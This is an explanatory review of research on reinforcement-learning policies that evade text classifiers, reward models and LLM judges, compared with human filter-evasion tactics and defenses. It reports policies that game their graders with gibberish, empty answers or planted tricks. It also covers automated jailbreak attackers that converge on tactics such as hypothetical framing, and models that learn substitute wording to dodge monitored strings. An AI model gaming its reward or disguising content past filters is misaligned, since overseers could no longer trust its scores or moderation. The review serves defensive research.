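The policy wrote 48 versions of each test sentence. Roth and colleagues counted a success if at least one version passed the checks and changed the classifier's label. With beam search, a method that keeps the most probable versions, the success rate on film reviews rose from 14.5% before training to 85.5% after. It rose from 11.3% to 88.1% on financial news, and from 42.2% to 95.8% against one of the question-type classifiers.

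The gain was much smaller when the policy sampled its versions at random, with the rate on film reviews rising from 30.6% to 46.8% at best. Beam search considers only likely outputs, and the untrained paraphraser's likeliest outputs rarely fooled the classifier. Training seems to have made successful rewordings likely enough for beam search to find. The published rates for film reviews and financial news come from the best of three runs in each condition, chosen on separate validation data.

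Three of the paper's authors then checked whether successful versions of 41 financial sentences still deserved the original label, without knowing which method had produced each version. Only 59% of the trained policy's sampled successes did, versus 50% for the strongest word-swapping program tested. All of the untrained paraphraser's successes kept the label, but the raters could judge it only on the 18 sentences where it had succeeded.

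The success rates therefore overstate how often the policy fooled the classifier with the message intact. It is unclear by how much, because a sentence with several successful versions may have had both valid and invalid ones. Requiring the label to stay the same is also a strict test for financial news. A sentence can drift from neutral to mildly positive without contradicting the original, so the contradiction check would often miss this.

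Some of the successes are recognizable euphemisms. One rewrite replaced a statement that net sales "decreased" to a lower figure with one that they "were limited" to it, and the classifier's label changed from negative to neutral. Both figures are still in the sentence, so an investor would see the fall. In the question experiment, "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", which the classifier labeled as a question about an abbreviation. The new question is fluent but arguably has a different meaning.

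People given a similar task changed the meaning about as often. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in film reviews. They saw the classifier's confidence after every change. When told to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, but independent raters found that only 58% of those successes kept the original sentiment. In an earlier exercise without these instructions, they had succeeded 86% of the time.

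The 58% and 59% figures are close partly by luck, since the texts, labels and raters differed. But the crowdworkers and the policy were in similar positions, because both received an exact score for fooling the classifier and neither had readers who would complain if the meaning changed. One word-swapping program kept the sentiment in 93% of its successes on the same film reviews, so it is possible to fool a classifier without losing this much meaning.

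The crowdworkers averaged 10.9 queries to the classifier for each successful example that preserved the sentiment, while the averages for the four programs they were compared with ranged from about 290 to 141,000. Once trained, Roth and colleagues' policy needed only 48 queries per sentence, but training it could take about 143,000 queries for each pass through the 2,972 film reviews.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined the words the crowdworkers chose. People's substitutes were typically about 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced, while the programs' substitutes were between 4.5 and 12 times rarer. People also stayed closer to the original meaning than three of the four programs, by a standard measure of word similarity. They replaced words that carry an opinion somewhat more often. Nobody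 has made the same measurements for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether its word choices would be more like a person's or a program's.

### The behaviors beside human tactics

Roth and colleagues list 17 behaviors that appeared during training and illustrate them with versions of one film review, which praises the film's ambition but says it fails to entertain. The table compares these behaviors with the human tactics catalogued above.

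| Policy's behavior | Closest human tactic | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Case changes | Odd capitals in respelled words | Yes |
| Added or removed punctuation | Symbols between letters | Yes |
| Unusual characters | Look-alike characters | Yes |
| A fragment in another language | Language switching | Yes |
| An added rhetorical question | Insinuation | Yes |
| Synonyms and genuine paraphrase | Euphemism | Partly |
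| Double negatives | Roundabout phrasing | Partly |
| Added contrast phrases (banned) | Added benign words | Partly |
| Inserted phone numbers | Added benign words | Mostly not |
| Padding and repeated phrases | Added benign words | Mostly not |
| Truncation | Splitting a message | Mostly not |
| Very short sentences (banned) | None | No |
| Contradictions | None | No |
| Shuffled phrases and broken grammar | None | No |

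The policy's tricks and people's overlap, but less closely than the table may suggest. People who put Latin letters inside an Arabic word expect readers to recognize the word. The policy turned "ambitious and" into the French "ambitieux et", which an English reader can also guess, but its reward didn't depend on a reader guessing correctly. T5's original training included translation into French, which probably made such fragments easy for the policy to produce.

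Some of the listed behaviors may not have fooled anything. The film-review classifier was an "uncased" model, which converts capitals to lowercase before processing a text, so case changes shouldn't have affected its verdict. The policy may have produced them by chance without losing any reward. Roth and colleagues say that some of the behaviors violated the checks and others did not, but they don't report how often each occurred. The list therefore records what the policy tried, much as the Roblox study records what persistent users tried, and doesn't distinguish rare accidents from common exploits.

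Padding and adding phone numbers both resemble the way spammers add benign words, but spammers keep the advert readable. The policy padded the sentence by repeating "and" until it reached the maximum length. A phone number could work like a spammer's benign word if the sentiment classifier associates phone numbers with neutral text, but Roth and colleagues did not test this.

Truncation and contradiction differ more from human evasion. Like the refusals described earlier, they earn the policy its reward by changing what the text says. Someone who splits an insult over two messages still sends the whole insult, but the truncated review ends after praising the film's ambition and omits the criticism. The contradictory version claims that the film does entertain. The classifier would be right to rate either version as more positive.

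*Residuals of Humanity* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026) describes a policy that evaded a detector of AI-written text largely by using shorter, simpler and less varied language.

Five of the human tactics are missing from the list: sound-alikes, abbreviations, emoji, code words and splitting. The setup explains most of these gaps. The policy wrote one text at a time, so it could not split content across messages. A code word would fail a meaning check that hadn't learned its coded meaning. The acceptability check probably penalized respellings and emoji, and a paraphraser would rarely have written them to begin with. The absence of these five tactics is therefore weak evidence that policies in general avoid them.

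### Why a policy finds some tricks and not others

The starting model had an even clearer influence in an older experiment. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, first trained a model on millions of paraphrases with random spelling changes added. They then used reinforcement learning to make it fool classifiers of film reviews and news. The finished policy used both misspellings and paraphrases, which were already in the examples it was first trained on. Reinforcement learning made it much better at choosing where to apply these changes. Its rewritten reviews lowered the film classifier's accuracy by 38% before reinforcement learning and by 79% afterwards.

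In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) trained a paraphraser against classifiers of hate speech, offensive tweets, film reviews and news. Half of the reward was for lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and half was for mutual implication, a measure of how far the original and the paraphrase imply each other. In the published examples, including the hateful ones, the policy reorders clauses and substitutes ordinary words. None of the examples disguises a word with symbols or a new spelling.

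The experiment favored rewording over surface disguise, so this result may not show that policies prefer rewording when they face a toxicity classifier. Kassem and Saad removed punctuation and capitals from all their data and started from a model trained on fluent paraphrases. An exact copy of the original also earned nearly half the maximum reward, because it implied the original perfectly. Training failed to produce an effective attack against one hate-speech classifier.

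Human raters in this study checked only film reviews, and found that 72% of 36 sampled examples kept their original sentiment. Nobody rated whether the rewritten hate speech was still hateful. The policy could also earn the reward by making harmless text look hateful, as well as by making hateful text look harmless.

Replacing a listed word with a substitute is enough to evade a word list. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found that models penalized for using certain strings learned to write substitutes for them.

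A policy can exploit a grader's systematic error only if it can reach whatever triggers it, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined this condition with how often the grader makes the error, which gave them a prediction that they could record before training. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with other language models judging its answers. For each known trick they computed

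exposure = N · p · FPR

where N is the number of answers per training step (256), p is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of such answers that the judge wrongly accepts. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about 3 rewards per step. A trick that always passes but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns about 1.3, so the formula predicts that the policy will exploit the more common trick first.

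Lyu and colleagues planted 14 tricks, such as answering with a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", in the fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy later exploited a trick in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the trick it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That trick had the highest rate of fooling the judge in only 6 of those runs and was the most common in the starting model in only 2.

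When the researchers planted nothing, the policy did not exploit any of these tricks within 300 steps. In one such run, only 5 of 76,800 answers used a known trick. This fits the earlier prediction that policies rarely find tactics that the base model almost never samples, although a longer run might have given a different result.

Exposure predicted only the first exploit. In some runs, the policy later switched to a trick that fooled the judge more often, provided it was still producing that trick. A policy that begins with euphemism could similarly move to a tactic that passes the filter more reliably. A list of tactics compiled at the end of training may therefore omit one that dominated earlier.

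The policy used tricks only on problems it rarely solved honestly. On easy problems, most answers already earned the reward, so a successful trick scored barely above average. If toxicity rewards work the same way, disguise should be less likely to spread when the policy can easily pass by being polite. This agrees with what Wen and colleagues saw when they removed their message reward.

Nobody can calculate exposures for the 17 behaviors in the paraphrasing experiment, because Roth and colleagues did not publish how often each one appeared or how often it fooled the classifier. With both figures, readers could also see which human tactics were available to the policy but did not fool the classifier.

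### Gibberish and empty answers

Some high-scoring outputs have no human counterpart because they don't mean anything. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for meaningless text that gets high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

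Researchers let a policy write an ordinary answer but replaced its tokens before the reward model scored it. A language model represents each token as a number. In one setup, the researchers kept the numbers but looked them up in a different model's vocabulary. In the other, they shuffled the vocabulary at random and kept that shuffle throughout training. Both setups turned fluent answers into nonsense, and the policy received the reward model's score for that nonsense.

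| Text given to the reward model | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Trained policy, other model's vocabulary | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Trained policy, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | 100% |

The low score for random tokens rules out the possibility that the reward model gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. With the shuffled vocabulary, the policy's nonsense scored −18.15 on average before training, so reinforcement learning had to find the patterns that worked. Some of these patterns depended on length. In the setup with the other model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens scored only about +7, while the full 2,048 scored above +30. The attack also worked on a second reward model from the same developers, though by a smaller margin, with gibberish averaging +16.86 and +14.81 against +8.12 for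 GPT-5.

These results show that such holes exist in a leading reward model, but not that ordinary training would find them. The exchange of tokens freed the policy from the constraint of natural language, since it could write likely words and still deliver gibberish. Zhang and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty. An ordinary policy would have to generate the improbable tokens itself, and a KL penalty would reduce its reward for each one.

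Ordinary training has also found simpler nonsense that fools a weaker judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a policy that learned mathematics with no exchange of tokens. A small language model, fine-tuned to check answers, helped to grade it. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and the checker accepted both. Policies trained with several other checkers did not show this divergence.

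An empty answer can also fool a judge. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports 20 training runs on mathematics in which a judge wrongly accepted 13,190 answers, of which 11,594 (88%) were empty. One policy wrote coherent solutions up to step 149 and nothing by step 170. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies trivial answers that judges accept. The work began after a training run scored by a much larger judge collapsed in a similar way.

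A toxicity filter is right to accept an empty reply, which is harmless, whereas a mathematics judge that accepts an empty answer has made a mistake. A policy rewarded only for passing the filter would therefore earn full reward by saying nothing. The nearest human equivalent is avoiding a subject altogether, as Zhao suspects Chinese video creators do with the most strictly policed topics.

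## Does one policy cover the range of tactics that many people use?

Human evasion tactics come from many people with different aims, each of whom needed only a few tactics. A policy has one set of weights and one reward. In several experiments, training converged on a handful of tactics that earned reward, and sometimes on only one.

Most of these experiments come from automated red teaming, where an attacker policy tries to draw harmful answers from another model. The attacker has to get past that model's training to refuse, whereas a policy with a toxicity reward has to get its own text past a filter, so the two may favor different tactics. The narrowing probably happens in both settings, because it comes from how reinforcement learning updates a policy.

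### Why training narrows a policy

Take a policy that uses tactic A in 40% of its outputs and tactic B in 20%. Both always succeed and earn 1, and the other 40% of outputs fail and earn 0. The average reward is 0.6, so every success is 0.4 above average, but A gets twice as many upward adjustments because it appears twice as often. If the policy stores one adjustable score per tactic, the expected change in each score is proportional to

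p(tactic) × (reward − average reward)

which is 0.16 for A and 0.08 for B. A's lead grows even though B works just as well. A reward for success alone does nothing to correct this, since a new tactic earns no more than a familiar one.

The formula for the ideal policy would keep A and B in their original ratio, but it assumes a KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that without the penalty, two common training methods eventually drive a simple policy of this kind to a single option if the learning rate is small enough. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same collapse in several domains where other options earned equal or nearly equal reward.

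A KL penalty preserves some of the base model's variety, but *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) shows that it also lowers accuracy in training somewhat. The reduction can be small or severe. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a small model trained with a penalty weight of 0.3 kept nearly all of its variety on one task and solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, it solved only 20.7% with the same weight, while a method that rehearsed earlier solutions reached 81.6%.

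### Counting the tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) lists 35 tactics that people used in real chatbot conversations. The researchers collected prompts from conversations that a moderation service had flagged and kept those that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They then read roughly 200 of these prompts to identify the tactics. The list includes coded language and implied harm but has no entry for misspelling.

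GPT-4 then searched 16,854 prompts and found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters. The 20 largest clusters made up only a small fraction of the total, so people also use many less common tactics. The number of clusters depends on how finely GPT-4 described each tactic. It also grows with the size of the sample, so samples closer in size give a fairer comparison. A collection of 666 jailbreak prompts found in the wild contained 510 clusters, while 400 prompts from PAIR, a program in which a language model revises its own attacks, contained 162. PAIR doesn't use reinforcement learning, so machine-written attacks can be less varied than human ones even before training narrows them.

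Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, used the list of 35 tactics to classify attacks from trained attackers. One attacker trained against a fixed defender. The other trained through self-play, in which a single model learned both roles, so the defender adapted as the attacker improved. The researchers sampled about 250 attacks from each attacker late in training, and GPT-4o labeled each attack with its dominant tactic.

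| Tactic | Fixed defender | Adapting defender |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed context around the request | 86.3% | 27.6% |
| Softer wording | Under "other" | 29.8% |
| Implied harm | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Moral justification | Under "other" | 10.7% |
| Coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Other | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Entropy | 0.90 bits | 2.20 bits |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Entropy measures how evenly the attacks are spread over the tactics. If *p* is the share of each tactic, it is

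H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

An attacker that always used the same tactic would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 35 equally would have an entropy of log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits. With the fixed defender, 214 of the 248 attacks used the leading tactic. That tactic contributes only 0.863 × log₂(1/0.863), or about 0.18 bits, to the entropy, and the rare tactics contribute the rest.

The effective number of tactics is 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally common tactics that would give the same entropy, H. The attacker with the fixed defender had an effective number of about two, although it used more than two tactics at least occasionally.

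Softer wording, implied harm and coded language are the tactics most like the euphemism, insinuation and code words that people use against filters. They made up 60.9% of the attacks when the defender adapted and at most 13.7% when it was fixed. The same base tactics were available in both cases, so the training conditions alone changed how closely the mix of attacks resembled human tactics.

GPT-4o labeled the attacks from a list of human tactics, so it could not identify a tactic that no person uses. It also gave each attack only one label, although the human prompts contained more than six tactics on average. The published counts leave out the untrained model, which may already have used detailed context more than other tactics. The gap in entropy was smaller when the attackers started from harmless requests (1.71 bits against the fixed defender and 2.29 against the adapting one).

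The attacker with the fixed defender also came to write about fewer subjects. It kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever the request, and only about 60% of its rewrites preserved whether the original was harmful or harmless. An attacker that stayed closer to the requests would have had to write about more subjects, but it could still have used one tactic for all of them.

### Three runs that narrowed

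*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) reported that its attacker ended up using a narrow set of framings. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, November 2026) found the same loss of diversity with different models and a reward based only on success. A 14-billion-parameter attacker trained alongside a smaller defender, which learned to refuse attacks that had worked.

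After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Software turned every attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), is

ADR = (sum of these distances after training) / (sum before training)

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained model's, and 0.75 means a quarter of that spread is gone. Three runs with different random seeds ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. In those runs, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%.

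The attacks did not narrow steadily. ADR rose as high as 1.66 early in one run, and in all three runs it first fell below 0.75 between the 10th and 12th of 24 updates. A short run of this attacker would therefore have shown too much variety, whereas the mathematics experiments described earlier suggested that a short run might show too few tactics.

Some of the measured loss occurs because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to lie closer together in this kind of comparison. Among attacks of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing that the measurements had fallen below 0.75, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are.

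ADR measures the spread of the text, not the number of tactics. Tava's software also sorted successful attacks into seven families. In the first run, 79% of the successes at the last update belonged to one family, hypothetical framing. In the third run, the four largest families made up 32%, 30%, 19% and 17%. Tava's entropy figures correspond to about two equally common families at the end of the first run and about four throughout the third. The third run's ADR fell by more than a third, but the run kept using several tactics.

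The family of tactics that includes euphemism, misspelling, encoding and splitting accounted for one of the untrained attacker's 20 successes, but only 0.1% of the 5,616 successes late in training. These tactics are the closest to human filter evasion. They may have worked poorly here because a defender that correctly interprets a disguised request can still refuse it, whereas a filter lets through a disguised word that it fails to recognize.

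Hypothetical framing accounted for none of the 20 successes before training and 63.2% of the late ones, while requests for the content in another format fell from 65% to 15.7%. This shift seems to be only weak evidence against the prediction that a policy settles on the successful tactic its base model used most, because the defender was learning to refuse whatever had worked. Format requests therefore probably stopped working, as they would after a patch. Twenty successes are also too few to show that hypothetical framing was rare before training. Nobody checked the automated family labels by hand.

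### Does an adapting defender preserve variety?

Training the defender doesn't always keep the attacker's tactics varied. They stayed varied in Liu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a tactic loses its reward once the defender learns to refuse it, so the attacker has to find another. But Tava also trained the defender, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues, and in both cases the attacker still narrowed to fewer tactics.

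Several differences could explain this. Liu and colleagues let the attacker reason privately before it wrote a prompt. Self-play without this reasoning produced the least varied attacks of the methods they compared, which suggests that an adapting defender isn't enough by itself to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues began with an attacker that had already trained against a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues also counted tactics across many requests, while Tava compared attacks on the same request.

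### Rewarding variety

Making the wording less predictable does little by itself to widen the range of tactics, because an attacker can phrase the same fictional framing in thousands of ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that act on the probabilities of individual tokens. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other stabilized the token probabilities but left the dominant strategy unchanged.

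OpenAI researchers had rewarded variety more directly two years earlier. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's Moderation service flagged the answer. Their simplest reward used only the Moderation score and a penalty for length. Their fullest version also rewarded the attacker for pursuing an assigned goal and staying close to an example, and it made several attempts in a row. After the first attempt, the reward for novelty was

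1 − (similarity in style to the most similar earlier attempt)

before some rescaling. The researchers computed this similarity after removing the part of each embedding that described the goal, so a new subject in the same format would earn little. They multiplied the novelty term by the reward for success, so a novel failure earned little as well.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
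|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Moderation score only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Penalty for resembling earlier batches | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Assigned goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus novelty in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The reward for style recovered much of the lost variety but moderately lowered the success rate. However, the attacker was trained on the same diversity measure the researchers used to evaluate it, and such measures are easy to exploit. Adding arbitrary text raised the diversity score, so the researchers penalized length. Attackers trained with the penalty for resembling earlier batches scored higher on diversity than those without it, but their attacks still looked fairly uniform to the researchers. The attackers also largely ignored their assigned goals. Those trained over several attempts got an answer that met the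 goal only 3% of the time.

The untrained attacker's high diversity is also misleading because 99% of its attacks failed, so some of the variety that training removes was never useful. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (April 2026) made a fairer comparison by looking only at successful attacks. Training raised their attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goals it had practiced, and its successful attacks were only slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

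The prompts may partly explain that small loss. A larger model had added a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request to each prompt, so much of the variety came from outside the policy. When Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for diversity, one attacker became more varied and did better on unfamiliar goals, but training collapsed under the settings that had worked best before. They ran each setup only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

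### What a narrow repertoire means for prediction

A narrow attacker can still be effective, as Tava's success rates show. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested human and automated attackers against the same defenses and found that both could get past most of them.

Narrowing does make the human catalogue less useful as a forecast. The list of 35 human tactics included the one that accounted for 86.3% of the attacks in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but no one could have predicted that share from the list. Knowing how popular each tactic was among people wouldn't have been enough either, because the tactic a policy uses most also depends on its base model's tendencies and on which tactics the particular filter or defender misses. The most-used tactic can also change during training, as it did in Tava's runs.

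Repeating the training with new random seeds may not show which other tactics a policy could have used. Hypothetical framing was the largest family of tactics at the end of all three of Tava's runs, though its share ranged from 32% to 79%. Training policies from different base models, or against different filters, would better test how many human tactics reinforcement learning can find.

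## Do defenses built against human evasion also work against a policy?

When people get past a filter, its developers can undo the disguises before the filter reads the text, train the filter on disguised examples, or keep retraining it as new tactics appear. All of these methods have reduced evasion in tests, but the attackers were almost always people or search programs, so the results are only indirect evidence about policies. Wen and colleagues came closest to a direct test by running a repaired classifier on their trained policy's replies, but they did not train a new policy against that classifier.

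### Undoing the disguise

A filter can try to turn a disguised word back into the original before it scores the text. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) tested how well spelling correctors do this. They took toxic comments from a public collection, found the word that most affected a classifier's score, and replaced it with a respelling that ANTHRO had collected. Crowdworkers discarded the unconvincing results, which left 1,339 sentences.

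Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. The researchers ignored capitalization when checking the corrections, so words disguised only by odd capitals nearly always counted as restored. The correctors did worse on repeated letters (29% to 70%) and symbols (32% to 81%). The corrector that did best on symbols restored only 54% of the words with repeated letters.

At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the same sentences with one word altered. Ye and colleagues did not report Perspective's scores for the corrected sentences, so it is unclear how much of this drop a corrector would reverse. They did find that Perspective had improved on disguises from earlier papers. Doubling one letter of "idiot" had once cut a comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20, but the misspelled comment scored 0.88 in 2022.

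Le and colleagues tested this kind of defense against a search program that replaced the important words of a toxic text, one at a time, until a classifier no longer labeled the text toxic. The classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models. Before the text reached them, software stripped accents, turned look-alike characters into ordinary letters and corrected spelling.

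Disguises made by a simple rule were easy to undo. A program that only added accents fooled RoBERTa almost every time, but at most 17% of the time once software stripped the accents. Respellings collected from people still succeeded 73.7% of the time with all three defenses in place. The spelling corrector lowered their success rate by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for TextBugger's rule-based variants. Spelling correctors rely on lists of common misspellings or on a limit to how many letters may differ. An attacker needs only one variant that the corrector misses, and can exceed the letter limit by repeating a letter a few more times.

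None of these researchers tested their defenses against a trained policy. Character normalization would probably work against the unusual characters that Roth and colleagues' paraphrasing policy produced. It would do nothing about the sarcasm and euphemism of Wen and colleagues' policy, because those replies use ordinary words, spelled normally.

A filter can also treat the disguise itself as a warning sign. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to mark disguised words in five languages and label how they were disguised. The labels covered symbols in place of letters, inserted punctuation, reordered syllables, and mixtures of symbols and punctuation. The model reached a weighted F1 of 88 out of 100, but the researchers had generated the disguises in both the training and the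 test data with their own program. People's respellings are more varied than what such programs produce, and the model can't detect a policy that hints at its meaning in ordinary spelling.

### Training on disguised text

Developers can train the classifier to recognize disguised words instead of correcting the text. Le and colleagues collected respellings from 34 million news comments, kept separate from the texts the attacker drew on, and added them to BERT's training data. They also built a classifier that received only a code for each word's sound, so "dirty" and "dirrrty" had the same code. The table shows how often the search program got toxic comments past each classifier.

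| Classifier | Attack with people's respellings | Attack with TextBugger's variants added |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 72% | 82% |
| BERT trained on respellings | 41% | 72% |
| Sound-based classifier | 14% | 86% |

The sound-based classifier was by far the best defense against respellings that keep a word's sound. It became the worst of the three when the attacker could also use variants that change the sound, such as swapped or mistyped letters. Training on respellings held up somewhat better, but the attack still succeeded most of the time. A policy could also switch to variants that change the sound if its base model sometimes produced them.

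Machine-made examples gave better results in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces ToxicTrap, a search program that ranks the words of a toxic text by their effect on the score, then replaces them with synonyms or altered spellings. ToxicTrap fooled a classifier of offensive tweets 72% of the time. After the researchers trained the classifier on ToxicTrap's successful attacks, the rate fell to 11%. Training it instead on examples from five other attack programs lowered ToxicTrap's rate to 6%.

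This is good evidence that training on a varied set of examples can protect against an attack that was not among them. Bespalov and colleagues suggest that the attacks share underlying patterns. All of the attacks make small changes to individual words, whereas a policy can rewrite the whole text. The broader training also lowered average recall across the categories on ordinary tweets from 71% to 64%.

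Some of the training examples may also have taught the classifier to flag harmless text. In one case, ToxicTrap turned a profane complaint about a band's arena tour into a complaint about a "lousy" tour and counted this as a successful disguise, even though the new sentence was no longer toxic.

### Retraining as tactics change

Human tactics change, so a filter trained once may soon be out of date. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with nine kinds of altered text, including repeated letters, masked letters, abbreviations and distracting words added around a comment. A detector trained on one kind usually did well on that kind but often did little better than chance on others. A detector trained on all nine in sequence became worse at handling the earlier ones and ended with an average accuracy of 78.3%.

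Their system, ContiGuard, reached 86.5% accuracy, slightly more than a detector trained on all nine kinds at once. It keeps a few examples of each earlier kind for later training. It also prompts a language model to explain what the altered text might mean and which clues suggest toxicity, then gives the detector this explanation along with the text. Without the explanations, accuracy fell to 82.0%. ContiGuard also did better on the NoisyHate sentences than the best detector in the original NoisyHate tests, so its training carried over to respellings written by people.

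Kang and colleagues prepared all nine kinds of text in advance, so no attacker reacted to the updates. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) used attackers who did. Crowdworkers submitted messages they considered offensive but hoped the classifier would mark as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the messages that got through, and workers attacked the new version. In each round a worker could earn up to five points, with two attempts per point. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

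Then the researchers let workers write replies within a conversation, and the score rose to 2.89. The classifier had learned from single messages, but many of the new insults depended on context. For example, when someone said they loved to read, one worker replied that reading the menu doesn't count.

Trying to evade the classifier also changed how people wrote. About 18% of the offensive messages in a comparison group, written with no classifier to beat, contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. Workers relied more on negation and figurative language. Wen and colleagues' policy also used indirect language, although its warm start had trained it to. Dinan and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ordinary offensive messages handled this change poorly. It scored an F1 of 13.7 on the third-round messages, while a classifier trained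 on the same number of adversarial messages scored 59.9.

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) ran four such rounds with 20 trained annotators and about 41,000 entries. The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second, then leveled off at 27.8% and 27.7%. The annotators were also gaining experience and looking for harder material, so the model may still have been improving in the last round. But it showed no clear improvement on implicit or subtle abuse, which fooled it 40.1% of the time in the second round, 53.8% in the third and 44.5% in the fourth. Implicit abuse is also the best-documented tactic of a policy trained to evade toxicity classifiers.

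Protection did not transfer fully even from one group of people to another. Vidgen and colleagues' second-round model did well on new entries by annotators whose other entries were in its training data, but its performance dropped substantially on entries by annotators who had contributed nothing to that data. A policy may differ from the people in the training data even more than this second group did.

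### A classifier retrained on a policy's replies

Wen and colleagues retrained a small language model on the BAD data plus 4,000 human-labeled toxic replies. Half of the replies came from GPT-3.5 prompted to be implicitly toxic, and half came from the researchers' trained policy. The table gives each classifier's recall, the share of toxic texts it caught.

| Classifier | BAD collection | GPT-3.5's replies | Trained policy's replies |
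|---|---|---|---|
| Original BAD classifier | 75.15% | 35.91% | 9.84% |
| Retrained without the policy's replies | 76.31% | 80.11% | 71.58% |
| Retrained on all 4,000 replies | 78.16% | 82.32% | 78.69% |

Retraining raised recall on the policy's replies by 68.9 percentage points, and 61.7 of those points required no examples from the policy. A developer could therefore have achieved most of the improvement by prompting a language model, before training any policy.

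The percentages are based on 183 toxic replies by the policy. The original classifier caught 18 of them, the version retrained without the policy's replies caught 131, and the fully retrained version caught 144. The difference of 13 between the two retrained versions could be due to chance or to the amount of data, because leaving out the policy's replies halved the number of new examples. An experiment with 4,000 replies from GPT-3.5 alone would distinguish between these explanations.

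The protection may transfer less well to other policies. Wen and colleagues' policy had learned to insinuate from GPT-3.5's replies, so the examples and the replies to be caught came from the same source. A policy that found its tactics by itself might write differently. The experiment also doesn't test examples written by human evaders, since language models wrote all the added replies.

Recall alone can't show that the new classifier is useful, because a classifier that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%. If all 4,000 added replies were toxic, as the paper's description suggests, the classifier may have learned partly to flag the fluent style of newer language models. Testing it on harmless replies from GPT-3.5 and the policy would show whether it did, but Wen and colleagues report no false-positive rate.

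They also didn't train a fresh policy against the new classifier, which still missed 39 of the 183 toxic replies. A new round of reinforcement learning would start by making replies like those more common.

### Why a fixed test overstates safety

A fixed test measures how well a filter handles attacks someone has already written. A policy trains on the filter's current scores, so if developers repair the filter and continue training, the policy adapts to the repaired version.

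A training run samples so many replies that even a filter with a low miss rate lets some disguised ones through, and training reinforces them. If the reward uses the classifier's raw score, the policy can also learn before any disguised reply gets through, because a slightly lower toxicity score earns more reward.

The attackers in the tests above had far fewer opportunities than a policy can get during training. Dinan and colleagues' workers had at most ten attempts per round, and ToxicTrap averaged fewer than 80 queries per tweet against the retrained classifiers. Roth and colleagues' paraphrasing policy could query its classifier about 143,000 times in a single pass through its training data.

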